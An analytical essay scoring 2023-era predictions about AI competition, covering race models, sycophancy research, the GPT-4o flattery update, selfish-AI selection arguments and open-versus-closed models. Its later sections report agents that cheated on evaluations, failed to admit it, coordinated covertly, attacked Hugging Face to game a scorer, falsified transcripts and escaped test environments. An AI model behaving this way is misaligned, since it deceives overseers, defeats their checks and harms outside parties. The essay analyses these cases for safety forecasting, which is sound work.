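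Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2023 that developers would hold back dangerous systems. In remarks collected in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* (2023) and the comments below it, he said that if nobody finds a good way to make advanced AI safe, "we won't deploy them". He compared AI to cars and aircraft, which engineers made reliable through "iterative refinement" (quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*), with some people hurt along the way. He wasn't relying on customers alone, since in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)* he supports regulating AI products, as governments do with drugs and aircraft, and says a company should stop deploying a product if a small trial reveals real harm.

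Robin Hanson's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, April 2023) gives the fullest economic version of this argument. He expected many organisations to supply AI, and law and competition to push each of them to make its systems obey the law and give customers more of what they want. He argued that when a system misbehaves, the harm falls mostly on its maker and customers, so both have reason to monitor and test it. He accepted that firms sometimes cheat customers "in ways they can't see", but thought such cases were rare. Where failures might hurt outsiders more than the firms responsible, he suggested extending liability law and perhaps requiring insurance.

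The claim that hidden cheating is rare makes Hanson's version easier to test than Pinker's or LeCun's.

### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had already worked out the pessimistic prediction as a mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first AI, which they assume will be extremely powerful. The model works as follows:

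- Each of n teams has a capability c, which is a random number between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e is the teams' enmity towards each other.

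A large μ means that capability matters much more than risk-taking.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of finishing first rises by ε/μ. Finishing first, instead of letting a rival do so, is worth s × e, so the team gains seε/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added a risk ε of disaster, which costs it ε/n on average. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

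s = μ/(en), or s = 1 if μ is at least en

With five teams, full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. The table applies the paper's formulas to other settings, including cases where teams know their own capability or everyone's.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | μ | Disaster if nobody knows capabilities | If each team knows its own | If everyone knows all |
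|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In this model, risk is always lowest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capability. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut precautions. But the model doesn't always predict a race to the bottom. In two of the rows, two teams that mildly dislike each other, or whose capability matters a lot, take every precaution as long as they don't know where they stand.

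The model includes no customers, and its race has a single prize. AI companies have so far released one AI model after another, and a company that comes second can still sell its product. At full enmity, a team in the model is also no worse off after causing a disaster than after losing the race, which explains much of its willingness to take risks.

### When markets reward safety

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, connect the two predictions. They accept that markets normally give firms a reason to make safe products, but only if the firm and its customers know how safe the product is, and customers prefer safer products and act on that preference. Harm must also hurt the firm, through lost sales, a damaged reputation, lawsuits or fines. Liability law and regulation can supply that reason when customers can't see a danger or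 when it falls on someone else.

They doubted that AI met these conditions. Customers can't inspect a neural network for safety, and even its developers struggle to predict when it will fail. Much of the harm also falls on people who never bought the system. If a court uses a biased program to decide who stays in jail before trial, the people the program misjudges suffer more than the court does. Competition then makes speed more valuable, so a firm invests less in safety than it would if it were sure of finishing first.

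Drug companies also gain from getting to market early, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the likeliest reason is that regulation, liability and market forces already make them pay for much of the harm they cause. The race model shows how much such a cost can matter. If the team that causes a disaster also has to pay a penalty d, and nobody knows anyone's capability, the safety level becomes:

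s = (d + μ(1 + d)/n)/(e + d), up to a maximum of 1

With five hostile teams and μ = 1, a penalty as large as the prize (d = 1) raises safety from 0.2 to 0.7, which cuts the chance of disaster from 80% to 30%. The penalty only works if the firm survives and can pay it. Askell and colleagues point out that firms may give too little weight to catastrophes that would cost more than they own. They also concede that moving first may bring little advantage in AI, since late entrants in other industries often do better, and they describe their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios.

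These conditions suggest sorting faults by how the buyer experiences them. A programmer notices when a coding agent deletes the wrong file, but may never find out that the agent tampered with a test to pass it. A person who asks for advice may enjoy hearing that they were right all along. Customers can punish only the faults they notice, and competition for customers can worsen the faults they enjoy, even when nobody is racing to be first.

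### Do people prefer flattering answers?

Researchers call flattery and excessive agreement by AI "sycophancy". *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for use in training. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. The researchers also asked people to choose between answers that endorsed a misconception and ones that corrected it. People usually preferred a helpful correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot.

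Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied personal advice in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. Eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In two experiments with a total of 1,604 participants, people received either flattering or more critical responses about a conflict with someone else, which in one experiment was a real conflict from their own lives. Flattery made them more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated the flattering responses as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

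Carro (2024) got the opposite result in *Flattering to Deceive*. A hundred participants answered questions with ChatGPT's help, half of them using a version that always agreed with the user. They had to use their version in the first stage and could then choose whether to continue. People with the agreeable version trusted and relied on it less.

The difference probably comes from what the participants could check. Carro's participants could look up the answers and find out that ChatGPT had agreed with a mistake. Someone told that they were right to shout at their sister can't look that up, and may never hear the sister's side. If this explanation is right, competition will reward accuracy in factual work and flattery in personal advice, even though the same company sells both through the same chatbot.

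### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI accidentally ran a much larger test when it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models with several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like them. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

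OpenAI then tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and chose to rely on the test users' reactions. By Sunday, April 27, it had concluded from early use, including users' feedback, that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

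Users' approval helped make GPT‑4o sycophantic, and their complaints helped get the fault removed within days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the fault to the company's focus on short-term feedback. A person who gives one flattering answer a thumbs-up may still tire of a chatbot that praises everything. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and start testing for sycophancy before each release.

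The episode supports the optimistic prediction only for flattery that people recognise, because this update was so effusive that users noticed at once. A model made only slightly more agreeable could have won the same approval without provoking complaints, and the small trial would again have favoured releasing it. OpenAI's account also gives no sign that customers were leaving for a competitor.

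### Models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training for success with an audience makes models less truthful. They used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three tasks: selling electronics, campaigning for political candidates and posting about news stories. The models worked from real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles, and were told to stay truthful.

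For each item, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini, playing 20 characters, commented on both and chose one. One training method taught the model to imitate the message most characters preferred, and another also taught it to predict their comments. Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new items per task, and GPT-4o checked the messages for false or harmful content. The table gives results for the method that used comments.

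| Task and model | Contests won per 100, above an even 50 | Fault | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresents the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresents the product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
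| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one sales pitch, for instance, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although there was nothing about silicone in the product description. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%.

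The experiment shows that truthfulness can decline when nobody rewards it, but it is weaker evidence that lying wins customers. After sales training, Llama made about 0.3 more misleading pitches per 100 and won 5.9 more contests per 100. Even if every extra misleading pitch had turned a loss into a win, those pitches would explain only about a twentieth of the gain. Qwen barely sold any more after training, yet its rate of misrepresentation rose by 40%. Some of the increase may therefore come from the extra training itself. Comparing trained models with untrained ones can't separate that effect from the effect of pleasing the audience.

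A company could apparently remove the false claims and keep most of the extra sales. Whether it would do so depends on the conditions Askell and colleagues describe. The simulated shoppers saw only the two pitches and couldn't return the watch case or leave a bad review. Real shoppers can do both, and American law forbids deceptive sales claims. A voter who believes a false campaign message has no comparable remedy.

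### Agents that cheat

Agents that cheat on tasks are a better test of faults that buyers never see. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating as reaching a goal by a shortcut that the rules forbid or that falls outside the task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that in tests of hacking skill with 475 runs per model, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%.

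The models also often failed to admit that they had cheated, which makes the cheating harder for customers to detect. CyberScoop reports that more capable models were not more likely to cheat, and that the researchers suspected training methods were responsible. The differences among the three OpenAI models are small enough to be due to chance, so these figures don't show a race to the top or to the bottom.

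The security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own safety tests in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often AI agents cheated across 25 scenarios, and the rates for these five models varied enormously:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
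| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's results don't show developers converging on either honesty or cutting corners. The worst developers have neither copied the best nor lost their place in the market, as they should have if customers strongly rewarded honest agents. GPT-6.2 Astra, a leading model, has a low rate, which it should not have if competition forced everyone to cut corners. Google's two models differ almost as much as the best and worst in the table, so a buyer has to look up the particular model rather than rely on the company's name.

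One set of results can't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking, and Gray Swan's rates aren't comparable with the institute's, which come from hacking tests on older models. But both organisations' findings are public, so buyers can now see differences that were previously hidden, which is one of the conditions for markets to reward safety. If the optimistic prediction about informed customers is right, the high rates should fall faster than before.

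### Do businesses pay for reliability?

Businesses have more reason than most individuals to care about hidden faults, because they bear the losses when an agent's work turns out to be fake. Suppose each case of cheating costs a firm $500. An agent that cheats on 8% of tasks then costs the firm an average of $40 per task, and one that cheats on 0.8% costs it $4. The firm should be willing to pay up to $36 more per task for the second agent, but only if it knows the two rates.

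Anthropic has built much of its reputation on the idea that customers will reward safe AI. Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* quotes the company's president as saying in December 2025, "No one says 'we want a less safe product'", and adds that more than 300,000 startups, developers and companies use its Claude models. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* reports that the focus on safety was helping the company win over big business, and that many companies preferred Claude to ChatGPT.

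Amodei's statement is weak evidence that buyers pay for safety. She is describing her own company's selling point, and nobody asks for a less safe product, even in industries that sell dangerous ones. Companies may also choose Claude because it writes good code. A proper test would compare sales or prices of models that are equally capable but differ in reliability.

Anthropic also hoped that its rivals would copy it. In Time's *Inside Anthropic*, chief executive Dario Amodei argues that competing in the market can start a "race to the top" on safety, and the company had voluntarily constrained itself to encourage one. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). The race model would predict roughly this for a company whose rivals had made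 no such promise, although the decision alone doesn't prove that competition caused it.

### Verdict

Both predictions were too broad, and each did better on some faults than on others.

| Fault | "Customers will refuse it" | "Rivals will cut safety" |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers notice it, as with the GPT-4o update | Mostly right: OpenAI withdrew the update within days | Mostly wrong about the outcome, though OpenAI did release it despite its testers' doubts |
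| Buyers never see it, as with cheating by agents | Wrong so far: many leading models still cheat, some of them often | Partly right that such faults persist, but there is no clear sign that they are getting worse |
| Buyers enjoy it, as with mild flattery | Wrong: people rate flattering advice more highly | Right that competition can make AI less honest, but for a different reason |

For hidden faults, a baseline forecast that models would keep cheating at roughly the same rate fits the institute's figures better than either prediction does. Hanson's claim that firms rarely cheat customers in ways customers can't see has not held up well if it covers the behaviour of the AI systems firms sell. But he was writing about firms that cheat deliberately, and nobody has shown that developers wanted their agents to cheat.

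The pessimistic prediction's most important claim is that the first extremely powerful AI would come from a team that had skimped on precautions, and this is still unresolved. Neither side gave dates, so neither gets credit for timing.

Competition explains less of this record than either side expected. OpenAI added the thumbs-up signal to please its users, and a company with no rivals might have done the same. Cheating more likely comes from training that rewards the wrong thing than from pressure to release early. Competition may better explain why such faults last, since a developer gets no extra sales for spending months removing a fault nobody can see.

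Customers have disciplined AI companies most where failures are public and someone clearly has to pay for them, as with Waymo and Cruise in self-driving cars. They have done so least in personal advice and political persuasion, where the person using or reading the AI's answer may like it while someone else bears much of the harm.

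## Obedient or selfish AI

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, argues that competition among companies and armies works like natural selection. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, serving mainly themselves. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied that people breed AI much as they breed farm animals, and can breed it to be docile.

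### From competition to selfishness

Hendrycks calls a system "selfish" if it behaves in ways that help it, or systems like it, to spread, often at the expense of others. The system need not intend this. For example, a male lion that kills a rival's cubs will have more cubs of his own, so the habit spreads even though no lion plans it.

Natural selection needs three conditions, which Hendrycks takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin:

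1. Individuals differ in their traits (variation).
2. Later individuals resemble earlier ones (retention).
3. Some variants spread faster than others (differential fitness).

Hendrycks thinks AI will meet all three conditions. He expects many different systems to exist at once, because armies, companies and individuals want different things from them. He expects new systems to resemble old ones, because developers adapt existing models, reuse designs and training data, or train one system to imitate another. He also expects some systems to spread faster than others, as happened with web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users, and Microsoft built its replacement on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

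These conditions guarantee that some traits will spread, but not which ones. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the formal basis of the argument, makes this clear. If copies are faithful, then:

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of successors a system leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when systems with more of the trait leave more successors. Suppose half of all systems are selfish (z = 1) and half are obedient (z = 0). If users make three copies of each obedient system and one of each selfish system, the selfish share falls from 50% to 25%. If they reverse those numbers, it rises to 75%. Both cases meet Lewontin's conditions, so the argument needs separate reasons to expect selfish systems to leave more successors.

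Hendrycks offers several reasons to think that selection favors selfish AI. An agent that only has to avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that never breaks it. A system that merely seems useful may sell as well as one that is. A system that a company relies on in its daily work is harder to switch off, so it lasts longer. One that gains money and influence can achieve more for its owner, who then has reason to give it more to do. To keep up with rivals, companies hand over more decisions to AI and check fewer of them. Eventually, he expects, AI systems will design their own successors, and many generations may pass before people can react.

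His historical evidence is that AI has become harder to understand. Deep Blue, IBM's 1997 chess program, followed rules that people could inspect, while modern language models learn abilities that their developers didn't expect. Competition for performance probably contributed to this, but a system that people don't understand isn't necessarily selfish.

Hendrycks's definition makes it easy to confuse the two. He writes that an AI is often behaving selfishly when it automates a task and leaves someone jobless. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts an AI as selfish if it helps people develop more intelligent but less interpretable AI. By that standard, much ordinary technical progress is selfish and the prediction has already come true. The prediction worth scoring is the narrower, more alarming one that competition will favour AI systems that deceive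 their owners, resist being switched off, or gather power for themselves.

### Breeding for docility

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs meet them too. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. Breeders often killed dogs that attacked people, or kept them from having puppies, so selection made many breeds meek. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, but then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses. People decided which AI systems to develop and release. GPT-4 did not become GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild. The people choosing mostly wanted obedience, as Bryan Caplan had expected employers of brain emulations to.

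A domesticated AI system can still be dangerous. Some breeders want fighting dogs, and an army might select the most lethal AI it can build. Domestication also doesn't require a single breeder. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry considers the objection that nobody controls the copying of open-weight models. He replies that thousands of people bred dogs without a common plan, and their different tastes produced many kinds of dog. A criminal who adapts a model for fraud is still choosing its traits, so the result may be very harmful without being selfish.

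Hendrycks could answer that competition forces people to choose traits they would rather avoid. Boudry and Friederich reply that flying became much safer although airlines compete, because passengers care about safety. They also credit regulation and better engineering, so the example shows only that safety can improve under competition. They accept that AI may be harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has far more uses and its developers understand it less well. But for most of history, plant breeders controlled which plants reproduced without knowing anything about genes.

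The comparison with plants also supports the other side, because breeders could select only for what they could observe and sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) similarly argue in *Reply to Boudry* that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, and that tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures. A system that recognises a test might also hide its aims. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system with selfish aims to hide must already have acquired them, so hiding can't explain how selfishness evolved. That is a good reply to an argument about natural selection, but, as they acknowledge, it does little to reassure anyone worried about deceptive AI.

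Eric Drexler bases his objection on how developers train AI. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he writes that models are "optimized for task performance, not persistence". An animal has to survive to leave offspring, however clever it is, but a developer keeps a model that scores well even if it does nothing to protect itself. Drexler accepts that a system persistently pursuing an unlimited goal would have reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. But he thinks people can organise even very capable AI around limited tasks, with a budget and a deadline, so that such motives don't arise.

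Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* makes the stronger claim that nothing about a deployed model's future spread depends on whether it deceives anyone. This goes too far, because OpenAI used ratings from ChatGPT's users in training, so an answer that fooled a user into approving it could influence the next version. Still, people supplied the reward, and OpenAI withdrew the update that made ChatGPT flatter users when it saw the result.

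Both sides agree that if AI reproduced without supervision, blind selection could produce systems that seek dominance and resist being switched off. Boudry and Friederich call such unsupervised reproduction "going feral". Something similar happened on a small scale in Tierra, a simulated world in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites and deception evolved there although nobody selected for them. In the more recent Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents rewrite their own code, but Boudry classes it as breeding because people set the tests that largely determine which agents have successors.

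He also thinks someone will probably release self-copying AI eventually, by accident or on purpose. Attempts to remove it could then favour the versions that are hardest to remove, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with neither side winning permanently.

### When machines make machines

Breeders need to see what they are breeding. The economists Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, model an economy in which buyers may not see it clearly. Firms own machines that make both consumer goods and more machines. The main assumptions are:

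- Each machine's AI is a single number, h. The machine uses its first h units of output to make new machines and the rest to make goods.
- Every new machine carries a copy of the AI that made it, with occasional small errors. People can't rewrite the AI.
- The supply of electricity is fixed, but firms decide how much each machine gets, so they can unplug one.
- Firms maximise profit, and the price of a machine depends on what buyers can find out about it.

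Machines wear out after one round, so each has to make one replacement. People do best when h is exactly 1. Suppose a machine produces 1.5 units. With h = 1, it makes one new machine and 0.5 units of goods. With h = 1.01, it makes 1.01 machines and 0.49 units of goods, so it reproduces slightly faster than its neighbours and leaves less for consumers.

If buyers can see h perfectly, prices can keep selfish machines from spreading. When machines with h above 1 are worth nothing, a firm that owns one can't profit from its copies, so the firm gives it less electricity and it stops multiplying faster than the others. If buyers can't see h at all, every machine gets the same price and the same electricity, and the selfish ones spread. In the only stable outcome, machines make only more machines, and the electricity is split among so many that each produces just enough to replace itself, leaving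 nothing for people.

The striking result concerns buyers who can see almost everything. Suppose that they observe how many copies a machine made, plus a random error of at most a in either direction. Ely and Szentes prove that the good outcome is still unstable, however small the error is, as long as it isn't zero. The reason is that a machine with a slightly high h gains in proportion to its excess, but almost never gives a reading that a normal machine couldn't also give. Even if the market scraps all the copies whenever it sees such a reading, the greedy machines multiply each generation by:

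h × G(1 + a − h)

where G(x) is the probability that the error is no larger than x. They spread if the result is more than 1.

The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from Ely and Szentes. Suppose the error is at most 0.1, small errors are the most common, and the probability falls linearly to zero at the limits.

| Extra copies made | Chance of getting caught | Growth per generation |
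|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.125% | +0.37% |
| 1% | 0.5% | +0.50% |
| 2% | 2% | −0.04% |
| 5% | 12.5% | −8.1% |

The very greedy machines die out and the slightly greedy ones spread. Machines that make 1% extra copies double in number in about 140 generations. If buyers' readings were ten times as accurate, the fastest-spreading machines would make only 0.01% extra copies and would need about 14,000 generations to double. Better monitoring therefore can't prevent the bad outcome, but it can delay it for a very long time. The theorem identifies the stable outcome, but not how long the economy would take to reach it or by what path.

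The proof also depends on the largest errors being very rare. If all errors between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, machines making 1% extra copies would get caught 5% of the time, which would eliminate them.

The most important assumption for today's AI is that nobody rewrites the software. In the example, if firms reinstalled the original AI every 100 generations, the slightly greedy machines would multiply only 1.6-fold before each reset. Developers can do something similar by retraining or replacing a model. Ely and Szentes therefore give a good reason not to rely on prices alone, but people control only the power supply of their machines, which makes the machines already close to feral.

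### What agents did in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill, and each was supposed to work alone. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. The agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could get a passing score, rather than to steal the answers.

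METR's team spent only six days at OpenAI and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to analyse over a thousand long transcripts. Its conclusions about motives are therefore less certain than the fact that the attack happened.

The agents broke rules, tried to deceive the scorer and harmed an outside company, which is much of what Hendrycks feared. But the market hadn't selected them for this behavior. One of the models was internal, so customers could never have chosen it. METR describes the agents' reasoning as mostly about passing the test. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, which doesn't look like a struggle for individual survival.

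Training explains the behavior better. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, during one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when the proper tools were missing or broken. Training rewarded some of them for this, including one that was supposed to recreate a program but gained access to the original and copied the answer. Researchers call this "reward hacking", which means earning the reward by a method the developers didn't intend.

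Task difficulty mattered too. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board were related to the hardest 22% of tasks. The blogger Reece (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the agents rarely "gave up", even when a task appeared impossible. Drexler was right that developers don't train models to preserve themselves, but training for performance can teach a model to persist with a task long after it should have stopped.

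The market may have contributed indirectly. Customers want agents that keep working on hard problems. A heading in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes persistence as "valuable" but able to "amplify misalignment", meaning behavior that people didn't intend. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, inaccuracy spread because it came with the short answers that the market rewarded. Harmful persistence could spread in the same way. But a laboratory without rivals would also have wanted agents that don't give up easily, so competition isn't needed to explain the persistence.

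The problem extends beyond OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks, and by May 2026 METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions. A single count can't show whether such incidents are becoming more common. METR wants outside researchers to examine training data to find out whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, which would be the best test of the explanation above.

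OpenAI responded much as Boudry and Friederich would expect a breeder to. It stopped reinforcement learning on new models for two weeks, as reported in The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*. It is also making more use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, according to a summary quoted in *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*. If these measures work, the attack will have made it less likely that successor models have the same habits.

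However, breeders can select against misconduct only if they can detect it. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. This supports Müller and colleagues' worry about judging AI by its behaviour, because a developer who relies on such transcripts may reward the agents that hide their misconduct best.

Boudry is more optimistic. He cites the writer Will Rinehart, who argued that the pressure to release new models also gives companies strong reasons to build better tools for making models behave as intended. Boudry adds that models have scored better on tests of such behaviour over time. If that improvement carries over to real use, the trend is away from selfishness. But some of the improvement may disappear if models can detect tests and behave differently outside them.

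### The condition still missing

AI systems vary, inherit traits from earlier systems and spread at different rates. Nobody has shown that selfish systems leave more successors than obedient ones, though they could do so in the market or outside it.

For the market to select for selfish AI, buyers would have to favour, knowingly or not, systems that deceive or resist them. Evidence for this would be that, among models of similar ability and price, those that more often mislead their owners or avoid shutdown gain customers over several releases, and that developers then copy them. Cheating rates already differ greatly between leading models, so researchers could make part of this comparison now.

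Outside the market, AI systems would have to reproduce without human control. After the attack on Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI could still identify the model responsible and control its access, and that a model nobody could locate or shut off would be a harder problem. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They accept that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution", but think it could lead to evolution.

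Copying alone would not be enough, because selection cannot act on identical copies. Investigators would need to find that unauthorised copies differ from one another, that they pass on those differences, and that the versions best at avoiding removal become more common. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to have measurable thresholds for deciding when a system has become capable of evolving. Such thresholds would make Hendrycks's argument easier to test, and could give warning before the versions best at avoiding removal became more common.

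### Verdict

Hendrycks's prediction that competition would favor selfish AI had not come true by December 2026. Agents sometimes deceived people and evaded controls, as he feared, but there was no sign that such agents were displacing obedient ones. The simplest baseline prediction in 2023, that developers would keep selling systems that mostly follow instructions, was more accurate. Boudry and Friederich correctly expected developers to select against misconduct they could see, but their argument is less reassuring about misconduct developers can't see.

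He wrote about the coming decades without giving a date, so his prediction remains open and he gets no credit for timing. Much of it concerns a later stage, when AI systems run companies and design their successors with little human influence. He called his pessimistic scenario speculative and far from certain. His warning about what could happen is more defensible than the general rule stated in his paper's title.

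The misconduct seen so far probably came more from training and scoring than from competition for customers. Hendrycks contrasts his pessimistic story with an optimistic one, in which a single dominant laboratory builds AI that reflects its researchers' good intentions. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that removing competition would not be enough to produce such AI, because OpenAI's internal model did things its developers had not intended, and did them before any customer could influence it.

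The clearest misconduct occurred when agents were given very hard or impossible tasks and their results were scored automatically. Models have remained obedient where developers can still identify them, retrain them and decide whether they will have successors.

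## Small open models or large closed ones

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of this control, because anyone who has downloaded them can alter the model and keep running it. In 2023, Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, argued that cheap open models would overtake closed ones, while Matthew Barnett argued that the cost of training would leave only a few firms supplying the AI that people use.

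### The "no moat" memo

Sernau circulated his memo inside Google in early April 2023, according to Fortune (2023). A month later, the consulting firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked copy in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023). Patel and Ahmad wrote in their introduction that they disagreed with the memo. A moat is the investor Warren Buffett's term for a lasting advantage that keeps competitors away.

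The memo was a reaction to a few unusual weeks. Meta had released LLaMA to researchers in February, and someone leaked the weights in early March. Within days, hobbyists were adapting the model on a single graphics card. In early April, Berkeley researchers released Koala, which cost about $100 to train. People who compared its answers with ChatGPT's preferred Koala's or had no preference more than half the time. This was a weak test, since ties counted in Koala's favour and a short chat reveals little about how a model handles harder work.

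These projects were cheap because of low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. For example, one layer of a network might have a 5,000-by-5,000 grid of weights, or 25 million numbers. LoRA leaves these unchanged, trains two thin grids (5,000 by 8 and 8 by 5,000), and adds their product to the original. The thin grids have only 80,000 numbers to train, about 300 times fewer. People can also build on each other's adaptations. Sernau thought that many small improvements would soon matter more than a giant model's head start, and that a company that retrained from scratch would throw them away. He also thought companies couldn't keep secrets for long, because researchers kept moving between them.

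Three of his claims are testable. He predicted that open models "can and will eventually eclipse" OpenAI's unless the company changes its stance, and that people "will not pay for a restricted model" if a free, unrestricted one is comparable in quality. He also predicted that the best models in the long run will be the ones developers can improve quickly, by which he meant models with fewer than about 20 billion parameters.

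### Barnett's few firms

Barnett argued that it is cheaper to train one general model and adapt it than to train a new one for each task. He concluded that the market had room for only a few developers of such models, and that "being even 2 OOMs behind the lead actor results in effectively zero market share". Two OOMs, or orders of magnitude, is a factor of 100. He didn't say what this gap measured, but elsewhere in the post he counted orders of magnitude in training computation.

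He argues that fixed costs limit how many developers can survive. Suppose customers pay developers $30 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and keeping up with the leaders costs each developer $8 billion a year. Then at most three developers can break even, however cheap the models are to run. The argument assumes that developers must recover their costs by selling access to their models. If one of them gives its weights away, any company with suitable computers can sell access without paying for the training.

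### A lag of three to five months

The usual way to compare open and closed models is to measure how long ago a closed model first reached the best open model's score. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recounts that Epoch AI put this lag at 5 to 22 months in 2024, depending on the task. On an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months in October 2025 and has found an average of four since January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind on December 3, 2026. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights a month earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

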